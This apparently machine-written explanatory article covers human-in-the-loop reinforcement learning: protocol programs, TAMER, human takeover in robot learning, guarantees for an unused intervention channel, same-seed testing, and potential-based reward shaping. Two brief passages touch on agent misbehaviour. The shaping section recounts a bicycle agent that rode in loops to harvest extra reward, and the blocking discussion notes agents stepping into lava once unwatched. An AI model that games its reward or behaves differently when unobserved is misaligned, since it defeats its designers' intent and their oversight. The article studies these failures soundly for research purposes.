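# Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning and Optional Human Intervention

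## How do people steer an agent while it learns?

Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning is a group of machine-learning methods in which a person influences an agent while it learns a task by trial and error. The agent is a system that chooses actions and updates itself based on the rewards it receives. The person may score its behaviour, suggest or veto an action, or take the controls. Researchers use this help because trial and error is slow, and because some errors on a real robot or a real road are too damaging to make even once. Most of these methods also let the person do nothing. Intervention is strictly optional if an agent that receives no help behaves and learns exactly as it would if help were unavailable.

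The human feedback behind ChatGPT works differently. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system first learns a reward model, which predicts people's judgements, and then optimises the language model against it. People give those judgements by labelling finished outputs in batches, so nobody watches the model act and steps in as it learns.

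### States, rewards and values

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) uses a small gridworld in which an agent moves between cells, a few of which contain lava. Each cell is a state, and the moves up, down, left and right are the actions. Reaching the goal cell earns a reward of +1, stepping into lava earns −200, and every other cell earns 0. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such a task.

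The last ingredient of that model is the discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count now. A reward that arrives k steps later counts for γᵏ of its face value. The Q-value of an action is then the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action and follows its policy from there on. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, give it as

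Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where R is the immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the expected discounted reward from s′ onward. In the lava grid, cell 33 has lava immediately to its right. Suppose that γ is 0.9, that an episode ends at the goal or in the lava, and that the goal lies two safe moves from cell 33. The best action there has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while moving right has a Q-value of −200. Moving down into 33 from cell 34, just above it, is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, provided the agent plays well afterwards.

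That proviso separates two kinds of learning algorithm. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, Q-learning updates its stored estimate by the rule Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)], where α is a learning rate and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. SARSA replaces the maximum with the Q-value of the action the agent chooses next. Suppose the agent moves down from cell 34 to cell 33 and then, exploring at random, moves right, into the lava. Suppose also that α is 0.5, the old estimate for the move down is 0, and the estimates in cell 33 are already correct. Q-learning raises the estimate for the move down to 0.405, because the best action in 33 is still good, while SARSA lowers it to −90. Q-learning is called off-policy because it learns the value of one policy while the agent follows another. SARSA is called on-policy because it learns the value of the agent's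 actual behaviour, including its mistakes. The difference matters a good deal when some of the recorded actions are a person's.

Even an agent that trains alone depends on choices people made beforehand, such as setting the penalty for lava at 200 and letting the agent move in four directions. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, argues on these grounds that all reinforcement learning has humans in the loop, though he counts help during learning as a separate step from setting up the problem. The unassisted baseline, meaning the same agent trained in the same way with no channel for human help, is therefore unassisted only once learning starts.

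### The protocol program

Abel and colleagues model human help using an environment, an agent, a human and a protocol program that connects them. The environment is a Markov decision process. The agent is a function L that takes in a state and a reward and returns an action; it has memory and may behave randomly. The human is a function H with less restricted inputs and outputs. For example, H might take in the whole history so far and the agent's proposed action, then return the same action or a different one. The protocol program sits between the agent and the environment and passes on, changes or blocks signals according to human input. Like the agent, it receives a state and a reward and must return an action.

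Two extreme programs are one line long. "Agent in control" always returns the agent's action, L(s, r), without calling the human, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. "Human in control" always returns the human's action, H(s, r). Taken literally, this program teaches the agent nothing, because it never passes the agent a state or reward. Practical systems record what the person did and train the agent on that record.

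Much of the interesting work lies between the extremes, where control changes hands. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, a study of robots that learn from human corrections, write the resulting behaviour as a mixture,

π′ = g·πₕ + (1 − g)·π,

in which π is the agent's policy, πₕ is the person's, and g is the probability that the person steps in, given what has happened over the last few moments. If g is 0 at every step, the agent is in control throughout, and if g is 1 the human is. The formula covers only the actions that the robot executes. Two systems with the same g can still learn quite different things from the same session, depending on what they store and how they use it.

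A protocol program can alter the states or rewards sent to the agent, or the actions sent to the environment. Abel and colleagues count every combination of these three changes, which gives seven families of protocol. They also require the person to interact with the agent only through the program, so both agent and environment are black boxes to the person. An engineer can therefore swap one learning algorithm for another and keep the same human interface. But the agent cannot ask the person a useful question, and the person cannot tailor help to the agent without knowing how it explores or represents the task.

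The function L takes only a state and a reward, so the schema has no place for a suggestion such as "go left". An agent must be specially designed to weigh suggestions against its own estimates, and Abel and colleagues exclude such agent-specific methods from their framework. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) reviews a wider range of methods, in which outside information can enter an agent where it takes in rewards and states, where it does its internal processing, or where it selects an action. A program that treats the agent as a black box cannot change the internal processing.

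Bignold and colleagues also separate planned from interactive assistance. Planned assistance is fixed before training begins. In a well-known bicycle-riding experiment, for example, the designers decided in advance to give the agent extra reward for cycling towards its goal. Interactive assistance can come at any time while the agent operates, so the person can wait and see which mistakes it makes. The question of what happens when the person stays silent arises only with interactive assistance.

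### The forms of help

Researchers define "advice" differently. Najar and Chetouani use it for anything a teacher can communicate without performing the task, including a score given after the fact, and separate it from demonstration, where the teacher performs the task. They divide advice given during the task into guidance, which concerns the next action, and feedback, which concerns the last one. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, use "advice" only for suggesting an action when a certain condition is true. The narrower definition is more useful for comparing methods, because the agent receives suggestions and scores through different channels, and they can go wrong in different ways.

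| Form of help | What the person does | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Sends a positive or negative score for recent behaviour, for instance by pressing a key | A number, which replaces the environment's reward, adds to it, or arrives as a separate signal |
| Advice | Suggests an action | A suggestion, which the agent may weigh against its own estimates before it chooses |
| Block | Vetoes a proposed action before it reaches the environment | In Abel and colleagues' version, the same state again and a large penalty |
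| Takeover | Operates the controls in the agent's place for a while | The states and rewards that follow from the person's actions, if the system records them for training |
| Simulation or altered state | Decides when the agent may leave a simulator, or supplies a simplified description of the state | Simulated or edited states, in the same format as real ones |

An agent often cannot tell that a person has acted. When a person blocks a move in the lava grid, the agent receives a bad reward and stays in its cell, just as it would if it hit a wall that carried a penalty. Whether that confusion does harm depends on the task and the learning algorithm. Similarly, an agent that receives one combined reward cannot separate the person's share from the environment's. Some combined rewards still leave the best policy unchanged, and the standard example is potential-based shaping.

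### From interactive teaching to robots

The idea of instructing a learning program is older than most learning algorithms. John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker" in 1959, and Maclin and Shavlik brought advice to reinforcement learners in the 1990s, although their users had to write the advice in a programming language. In the 2000s, more research examined how untrained people could teach through simple signals.

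In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) studied how people used rewards to teach a simulated robot. The robot, a Q-learning agent in a virtual kitchen, learned from the sum of the human's reward and the environment's, so it still received the environment's reward when the human gave none. People used rewards to judge past actions, as the designers intended, but also to encourage actions they wanted next. A standard learner wrongly credits this encouragement to the action it has just taken. Thomaz and Breazeal added a way for people to guide the next action, and a second user study found significant improvements on several measures of learning.

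Knox and Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2008 and developed it in a 2009 paper. The agent learns only from a human trainer's feedback. The trainer watches it on a screen and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent fits a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's score for each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up discounted future scores as a reinforcement learner would. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered the long-term effects before pressing the key, so the score directly labels recent behaviour and the agent can learn to predict it through supervised learning.

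Timing is the awkward part. In Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, far too fast for a person to label single actions. TAMER therefore spreads each score over the recent past. If cₜ is the probability that the trainer meant the action at time t, and fₜ is the list of numbers describing that state and action, the agent forms the weighted sum F = Σ cₜfₜ. It then compares the actual score h with the prediction w·F, where w holds the model's weights, and changes the weights by

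w ← w + α(h − w·F)F.

For Mountain Car the probabilities covered delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, on the assumption that nobody reacts faster than that.

Knox and Stone tested TAMER, which learns from rewards given by a human trainer, with nine people training Tetris agents and nineteen training Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of each group could not program. By their third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while the other learners in the comparison cleared five or almost none. The best of those learners cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game after thousands of games, a level that TAMER never approached. The trainers had done two practice runs, and the results for the other learners came from other people's publications. TAMER's advantage was smaller in Mountain Car, where a well-tuned SARSA agent caught up after about five episodes.

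TAMER cannot learn without a trainer. Knox and Stone deliberately left out the environment's reward so that the trainer alone would decide what counts as good behaviour, and they used the game score only to evaluate the result. The agent updates its model only when the trainer's feedback is nonzero, because a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention or may have quit, satisfied. The policy therefore stops changing when the trainer leaves. Most Tetris trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game, and most agents played on unchanged from there. If the trainer never presses a key, the weights stay at their starting values. Silence therefore does not make TAMER worse, but a comparison with an unassisted baseline is of little use because the baseline would have no reward. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*,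 later brought the environment's reward back in, after the human training.

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) extended the method to raw images by replacing its linear model with a deep neural network that reads the screen of an Atari game. To reduce the feedback needed, they first trained the image-processing layers to compress game screens without human input, and they stored each piece of feedback so that the network could learn from it repeatedly. After fifteen minutes of feedback, the agent played Bowling better than humans do, and often better than its own trainer. Several deep reinforcement learning methods had scored only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270 after days of training. This margin probably overstates the method's advantage, because it comes from a single game known to be hard for autonomous learners. Like the original method, Deep TAMER also depends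 on its trainer.

Takeover has become an important way for people to help robots learn. *OHP-RL* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, traces it to interactive imitation learning, in which a person steps in when the robot gets into trouble and the robot learns to copy the correction. Later systems use the corrections in reinforcement learning, so the robot can outperform the person who corrected it. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) let an operator take over a robot arm with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moves in three dimensions, and fed the corrections to an off-policy learner. Their robots assembled computer motherboards and flipped objects in a pan, with near-perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours of training on most tasks. Unlike TAMER, this system has its own task reward, which comes from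 a classifier trained beforehand on human demonstrations to check whether the robot has finished the job. The robot can therefore keep learning when the operator isn't intervening, although Luo and colleagues found the corrections crucial on the harder tasks.

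## What does "unchanged when no help comes" mean?

Two copies of the same agent train in the lava grid, one alone and the other through a protocol program while a person watches and never intervenes. If both copies behave and learn identically, the program has silent-human equivalence, meaning that an unused intervention channel makes no difference to the agent. The definition includes learning because two agents can take the same actions for some time while their value estimates diverge.

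A person can choose not to intervene by doing nothing, approving every proposed action, or pressing a "skip" button. None of these should affect the agent. *FRESH* (2020) turns people's judgements into extra reward, but it lets them answer "not sure" or "skip" and doesn't train the agent on either answer. Evans's slides *Modular ("agent-agnostic") Human-in-the-loop RL* describe the framework he developed with Abel and colleagues, and include a blocking program that sends an action to the environment unchanged whenever the person considers it safe.

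### Never helped, no longer helped, badly helped

In the simplest case, the person never helps. A person may also help for an hour and then leave, or help badly. A method that handles one of these cases well can still fail in another.

Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen robot added the person's reward to the environment's, so its learning is unchanged if the person never sends one. If the person sends rewards and then leaves, their effect stays in the robot's Q-values until new experience overwrites it, and praise and punishment fade at different speeds. Suppose an agent picks its highest-valued action 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of four actions at random. If too much praise has made an action the highest-valued in some state, the agent chooses it on 85% of visits to that state, and with a learning rate of 0.5 each try halves the error, provided its other estimates are right. The agent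 tries a wrongly punished action on only 5% of visits, so that error takes about seventeen times as many visits to correct, and an agent that never explores may never correct it.

Methods also differ in how they treat a missing signal. TAMER skips its update when the trainer is silent, as the pseudocode in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) shows. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, describes a 2011 actor-critic method in which the trainer sends a reward of +0.5 or −0.5 and silence counts as 0. One part of the method estimates how much reward will follow from each state, and the other makes an action more likely if the result beats the estimate and less likely if it falls short.

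If its estimates start at zero and the trainer never responds, the actor-critic learns nothing, like TAMER. If the trainer teaches for a while and then stops, TAMER keeps its policy, but the actor-critic's estimates still include rewards that no longer come, so its updates gradually make the praised actions less likely again. Advise, another method in the survey, counts how many more "right" than "wrong" labels the person has given each action. With no labels, every count is zero, so the counts favour no action. If the person gives labels and then leaves, the counts remain, including any mistakes in them.

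Blocking does no harm if the person never blocks anything, but it can cause problems when the person leaves. Evans points out that some algorithms would keep trying a catastrophic action however often a person had blocked it. One example is the epsilon-greedy agent, which sometimes acts at random, so it may have learned the right values and still step into lava once no one is watching. Mistaken blocks can also do damage, because a person who blocks the only safe route to the goal takes the best policy away. Evans lists "Human can't make mistakes" among the protocol's requirements, with a question mark beside it.

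*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines safe interruptibility to mean that an agent people have interrupted several times should still learn to act as if nobody would interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong note that interruptions change the agent's history. The same is true of any help that changes what the agent does. Once a person has stepped in, no method can reproduce the run that would have happened without them, so designers can only make promises about the behavior the agent eventually learns. They can make much stronger promises when nobody has used the help channel.

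### Four guarantees for an unused channel

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so the same seed always produces the same sequence of "random" numbers. Let B(ω) be the full record of a baseline run with seed ω, including the agent's value estimates at every step. Let C(ω) be the record with the channel installed and a silent person. Four guarantees, from strongest to weakest, are:

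1. Same run: C(ω) = B(ω) for every seed ω. Programmers would call this exact reproducibility.
2. Same distribution: every possible run is as likely with the channel as without it, although a particular seed may give two different runs.
3. Same policy in the limit: as training goes on, both agents approach the same policy.
4. No worse than baseline: the expected final score with the channel is at least as high as without it.

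This ordering combines properties that researchers usually discuss separately, under names such as reproducibility and convergence, and is not a standard scale. Silent-human equivalence strictly means the same-run guarantee, but the same distribution is enough for most practical purposes, since nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another. Each guarantee implies the weaker ones, as long as the baseline settles on a single policy.

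None of them implies the stronger ones above it. Orseau and Armstrong list standard conditions under which Q-learning finds the optimal policy. The agent must keep trying every action in every state, and its learning rates αₜ must shrink so that Σαₜ is infinite while Σαₜ² is finite. Suppose installing a channel halves every learning rate. Σαₜ/2 is still infinite and Σαₜ²/4 is still finite, so the agent still reaches the same policy. It may take much longer, which matters for a robot that has only an afternoon to learn. An agent can also match the baseline's final score with a different policy, such as one that takes another route of the same length to the goal.

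The nearest published statement of the requirement seems to be in Evans's slides, where he sets three goals for a program that blocks catastrophes: keep their probability below a chosen threshold, minimise harmful side effects on learning, and avoid demanding too much of the person. As an example of the second goal, he says the agent should still converge to the optimal policy "(at same rate)". That is stronger than matching the baseline in the limit but weaker than matching the distribution of runs. It is also more ambitious than silent-human equivalence in one respect, because it applies while the person is blocking actions. Abel and colleagues make a similar but looser claim that their blocking program preserves the optimal policy with "only minimal side-effects on the agent's learning".

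### Why insist on it?

Silent-human equivalence lets researchers measure what help adds. Comparing only helped and unassisted agents doesn't separate the effect of help from the effect of other design changes. Suppose the unassisted baseline scores 60 and the same agent with a helpful person scores 70. If the agent scores 50 when the channel is installed but the person stays silent, help adds 20 points and the channel itself lowers the score by 10. If the silent version scores 65, help adds only 5 points, and the other 5 come from something else in the design, such as a larger neural network. Researchers can either show that the silent channel matches the baseline or run the silent version as a third condition.

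The property also matters when people stop paying attention. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes earlier work in which researchers deliberately made an agent behave worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed down. The trainer gave more feedback, but the agent's performance was lower. This could be useful for studying how to keep trainers engaged, but it would be bad in a robot whose operator has stepped away. Silent-human equivalence rules out this kind of dependence on an operator who never helps. It doesn't make the agent safe, though, because if the unassisted agent walks into lava, the agent with a silent supervisor will too.

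A third reason is reuse. Abel and colleagues say that adapting an advice protocol to each new learning algorithm takes substantial effort, and that modularity becomes more important as both protocols and algorithms grow more complex. If an unused program is exactly transparent, an engineer can put it around a new learner without retuning anything. The guarantee also holds when programs are combined. One program might handle blocks and another rewards, and if each is transparent when unused, the pair is transparent when neither is used. Evans lists ease of combining techniques as one benefit of a common framework.

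The main objection to strict identity is that it throws away useful information. Bignold and colleagues argue that treating an adviser as part of the environment handicaps the agent unnecessarily. An agent that has to learn from its environment finds out which berries are poisonous by eating them and getting sick, whereas an agent with an adviser can be told. It can also know beforehand that advice may come and what the words mean, which could reasonably change its behaviour before anyone gives any advice. In cell 33 of the lava grid, an agent that explores 20% of the time steps right, into the lava, on 5% of its visits. Its designer might let it explore freely if a reliable supervisor is ready to block that step, but make it much more cautious otherwise. Strict identity would require the same exploration in both cases.

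*Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) studies a related problem in which an agent has a limited budget of human advice. The best policy has to take that budget into account, so an agent that follows it has no reason to behave as if it had no adviser. An agent with an "ask for help" action also differs from the baseline because it has one more action to try.

These objections are convincing for systems meant to take account of the person's presence. For them, performing no worse than the baseline is a more sensible target than being identical to it. Being identical is the right target when a designer claims that the channel is a pure add-on. Most of the protocol programs in Abel and colleagues' framework look like add-ons, since their agents have no information that a person is there.

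### A silent run, step by step

Take a Q-learner with an exploration rate ε of 0.2, the value Abel and colleagues used in an experiment with a simulated taxi. An epsilon-greedy agent chooses among the |A| available actions with probability

π(a | s) = ε/|A| + (1 − ε) if a has the highest Q-value, and ε/|A| otherwise.

With four actions, the best-looking one has a probability of 0.85 and each of the others 0.05. Put this agent inside a program that lets a person veto actions. At each step:

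1. The program receives a state and a reward from the environment and passes both to the agent.
2. The agent updates the Q-value of its previous action, then draws random numbers to choose a new action a.
3. The program shows a to the person, who raises no objection.
4. The program returns a to the environment.

When no help comes, the run is identical to that of the unassisted baseline under the same seed. If at some step both versions have the same Q-values, the same state and reward, and random number generators at the same point in their sequences, then both agents make the same update, draw the same numbers and choose the same action. The program passes that action on, so both environments return the same next state and reward, and the two versions still match at the next step. Since they start out identical, they stay identical for the whole run.

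The argument depends on the program giving the agent exactly what the environment sent, calling the agent once per step and returning the agent's action unchanged. The program must also not change anything else that the agent or environment depends on, including the random number generator and the clock.

### How an idle channel can change the agent

These conditions are easy to break by accident. The examples below are engineering reasoning, not documented failures, except where a source is named.

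When g, the probability that the person steps in, is 0, the mixture formula leaves only the agent's policy. Orseau and Armstrong's model of interruptions does the same when the probability of interruption is 0. But an obvious way to code such a formula is to draw a random number at every step and hand over control if the number is below g. When g is 0, this program never hands over control, but it still uses up a random number at every step.

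Suppose the agent is in cell 34, where it rates down as the best move, and the generator's next numbers are 0.62, 0.13 and 0.71. The agent draws one number and explores if it is below 0.2. When it explores, it draws a second number to choose the move, and a value between 0.5 and 0.75 means left. Running alone, the agent draws 0.62 and moves down. Inside the program, which has already drawn 0.62, the agent draws 0.13, explores, draws 0.71 and moves left. The two runs differ from the first action, but the distribution of runs is the same because the agent's numbers are still just as random. This fault therefore breaks only the strongest guarantee, and giving the program its own generator fixes it.

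Waiting for a person is more serious because the environment may change during the wait. A gridworld does not change while someone decides, but a car at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres during a half-second pause. By the time the approved action reaches the wheels, the car is no longer in the state for which the agent chose it. The agent is now learning a different task, with different probabilities of moving from one state to another, and even its final policy may change. The documentation for Strands Agents' *strands.vended_interventions.hitl*, a component for software agents that call external tools, describes a similar approval step, in which a handler pauses execution before each tool call so that a person can approve or deny it. An asynchronous version keeps the agent's event loop running during the wait, but the tool call itself must still wait for an answer. A moving robot can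 avoid the delay by executing each action on schedule unless a veto has already arrived, but this gives the person less time to react.

An extra input can matter even if its value never changes. Designers might add a number to the agent's observations that is 1 when a person is in control and 0 otherwise. If no help comes, the number stays 0, which has no effect on an agent that stores its Q-values in a table. But a neural network needs extra weights for the extra input, and creating them uses more random numbers. Some common methods also scale all the starting weights by one over the square root of the number of inputs, so going from four inputs to five shrinks the scale from 0.5 to about 0.45. The starting weights then come from a slightly different distribution, which changes the distribution of runs too.

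Learning from human examples often means adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. If the term is a sum over human examples, it is zero when there are none. If it is an average, the program divides by zero. A designer may also give the two terms weights that add up to one, as in 0.5 × (reinforcement learning loss) + 0.5 × (imitation loss). With no human data, the imitation loss is zero, but the weighting still halves the reinforcement learning loss, which under plain gradient descent has the same effect as halving the learning rate. A term that pulls the policy towards a built-in model of the person's preferences would be worse, because it would affect every update even with no person involved.

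Data storage causes a similar problem. Suppose each training batch has 256 examples, half of them from a buffer of human corrections. If that buffer is empty, the program might stop with an error, wait forever for the first correction, or train on the other 128 examples alone. The last is the hardest to notice because training continues, but each update uses half as much data and is noisier, which puts the "unassisted" agent at a disadvantage. The program can avoid this by filling the whole batch from the agent's own experience until human data arrives, provided it samples that experience as the baseline would.

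### A same-seed test

A tester can find these faults by running the baseline and the silent-channel version with the same seed and comparing them step by step. At each step, the tester records the state, the reward, the action the agent chose, the action the environment received, the Q-values or network weights, and the position of the random number generator. The first difference between the records usually points to the cause. If the generator's position differs first, some code has drawn an extra number. If the weights differ first, the fault is probably in the loss or the training data.

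The blocking program should ask the agent for an action, check it, and return that same action. A bug that a reader could easily miss is a last line that calls the agent again and returns the new answer. The agent has memory, so it treats the second call as the result of the action it has just chosen. In cell 34 it chooses down, then receives cell 34 and a reward of 0 again, as if the move had left it in place. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, its estimate for down falls from the correct 0.81 to 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.77. The environment also receives an unchecked action. In cell 33 the person might approve a safe move, and the second call would still choose the lava with a probability of 0.05. The program is faulty even though the person has blocked nothing, and the same-seed test would show the extra update on the first step.

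The test needs a few controls. Two baseline runs with the same seed should match, but sometimes they don't, because some GPU operations add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. A run with one scripted intervention should differ from the baseline, which confirms that the intervention channel is connected. The runs must also be long enough to reach the relevant code, since many deep learning agents collect thousands of steps before their first update.

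A physical robot can't repeat a run exactly, so engineers would have to test the code in a simulator and measure any added delay on the real machine. They could also compare average results over many runs, but small changes are hard to detect this way. Suppose the channel lowers the success rate from 80% to 75%. With 20 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 13 percentage points, far too large to reveal the drop. Engineers would need roughly 560 runs of each version for a five-point difference to equal two standard errors.

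## Can rewards and advice leave the final behaviour alone?

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. To speed up learning, they gave it extra reward for making progress towards the goal, a technique called reward shaping. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the extra reward repeatedly, as Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) recount in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. The bicycle is researchers' standard example of shaping that changes the agent's final behaviour.

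Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the problem in a 20-by-20 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom right. An adviser adds 1 for every move right or down, since these moves bring the agent closer to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shortest path of 38 moves is worth about 32. An agent that moves right and left between two cells forever earns 1 on every other move, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50. In the experiment, the agent that received this reward directly got worse with practice as it discovered such cycles.

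*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards that language models write, warns that bonuses repeated at every step can still favour longer runs or a delayed finish. A one-time bonus can't accumulate like this, but it can change which route the agent prefers.

### Extra rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids these loops. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), known as its potential, and pays the agent

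F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted total of these payments is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. In a task that never ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as long as the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1.

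Take three states, A, B and a goal G, with potentials of 2, 4 and 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and reaching G earns a reward of 1. The agent can move between A and B in either direction, and from B to G. The shaping payments are:

- A to B: 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6
- B to A: 0.9 × 2 − 4 = −2.2
- B to G: 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4

The direct route from A earns a total shaping reward of 1.6 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2. An agent that returns to A once before finishing earns 1.6 − 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.81 × 1.6 − 0.729 × 4, which is also −2. The task reward is worth 0.9 on the direct route and 0.729 with the detour, so the direct route is better by 0.171 with or without shaping. Every move out of B includes the same −4 term, so the shaping doesn't single out reaching the goal for a penalty.

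Shaping also leaves the ranking of actions in each state unchanged, because it shifts all their Q-values by the same amount. The best achievable Q-value with shaping is Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). In B, going to G is worth 1 and going back is worth 0.81, and shaping lowers both by 4, to −3 and −3.19.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of shaping that changes during training, gives a potential of 0 at every terminal state as the standard condition. If G had a potential of −10 instead, a term of −8.1 would remain on the direct route but only about −6.6 with the detour, so the shaped agent would put off reaching the goal.

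Potential-based shaping preserves the policy that the agent eventually reaches, but it can change how the agent behaves while learning. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 proof by Eric Wiewiora that, for a Q-learner with a table of values, shaping is equivalent to changing the starting estimates. The shaped agent in the example makes the same choices as an unshaped one that starts with estimates of 2 for every action in A and 4 for every action in B, provided both choose greedily or epsilon-greedily. A good potential therefore helps the agent early on, while a bad one hinders it until experience corrects the estimates. Of the four guarantees for an unused channel, a nonzero potential keeps the same policy in the limit but gives up the same run.

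Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward between states is safe in every environment, though some can be safe in particular environments. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result by characterising all the reward transformations that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

### Turning advice into a potential

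Advice such as "go right here" is about an action, but potentials score states. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) extends potentials to pairs of states and actions, with a shaping reward of γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). This offsets the Q-value by Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action.

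This version is awkward to use. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an expert who assigns a potential of 1 to a favoured action and 0 to everything else. Ignoring discounting, the agent then receives an extra reward of 0 − 1 = −1 for taking the favoured action, which discourages it. The expert could fix this by also assigning potentials to the states and actions that follow, but that requires knowing how the environment works.

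Their solution, dynamic potential-based advice, lets the adviser supply any reward function, R†, and has the program learn a suitable potential from it. After each step, the program updates

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[−R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)],

where β is a learning rate. This is the SARSA rule with the adviser's reward turned negative. Once the potential settles, the bracket averages zero, and rearranging it gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a) on average. The agent therefore receives roughly the reward the adviser intended, in the form of a potential difference.

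Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the method also preserves the optimal policy. By their derivation, the offset in the Q-values is Φ₀(s, a), the potential at the start of training. If the program sets every starting potential to zero, the agent has nothing to add back and can choose the action with the highest shaped Q-value.

The early results were good. In the 20 by 20 grid, over 50 runs of 100 episodes, the advised agent learned much faster than the unadvised one and didn't fall into reward cycles. In cart-pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, the adviser gave a reward of 0.1 for pushing in the direction the pole was leaning. The advised agent balanced the pole reliably after 30 episodes and beat four alternatives, including one that added the same advice directly to the reward. *Shaping Mario with Human Advice*, a demonstration by Harutyunyan,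 Brys and colleagues, used a potential-based framework to let people advise a Mario-playing agent while it learned.

### Where the proof goes wrong

Behboudian and colleagues found the error in the starting point of the sum. The derivation adds up the shaping payments from the first step of training, when the potential is still Φ₀. But an agent visits the same state many times, and the sum that matters is the one from the current step onwards. For a visit at step t, it is

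[γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ] + γ[γΦₜ₊₂ − Φₜ₊₁] + … = −Φₜ(s, a),

where each potential applies to the state and action at that step. Everything later cancels, as before, and the shaped Q-value is Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a). The offset is the current potential, which has been changing with the advice since training began. Starting it at zero corrects the first choice and no others.

Suppose in some state the best action is truly worth 0.9 and another is worth 0.6. A mistaken adviser has praised the worse action until its potential reached −1, while the best action's potential is still 0. The shaped values are 0.9 for the best action and 0.6 − (−1) = 1.6 for the worse one, so the agent picks the wrong action. Adding the current potentials back restores the true values of 0.9 and 0.6.

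A potential can change during training without altering the final behaviour if it depends only on the state, according to a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that Bahrpeyma reviews. Each shaping reward must use the potential of the state the agent leaves, taken when it leaves, and the potential of the next state, taken when it arrives. At any moment, such a potential shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. Dynamic potential-based advice fails because its potentials also depend on the action and the agent doesn't correct for the resulting offset.

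To check the proof, Behboudian and colleagues built a grid of four cells. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and an adviser gave it 1 for each move away from the goal. They used a discount factor of 0.3, allowed up to 100 steps per episode and averaged the results over 50 runs. With dynamic potential-based advice, the agent never settled on the shortest route. Raising its initial exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 didn't help, so stopping exploration too early wasn't the whole cause. An agent that added back the current potential learned the best policy despite the bad advice.

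The corrected method no longer helped when the advice was good. In the same small grid, with an adviser who rewarded moves towards the goal, it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues trace this to a lag between the two uses of the potential. Good advice keeps lowering the potential of a praised action. If the potential was −0.2 when the agent received its shaping rewards, the action's Q-value rose by about 0.2. By the time the agent chooses again, the potential may be −0.5, and adding it back leaves the action 0.3 below its true value, which biases the agent against the action the adviser recommended.

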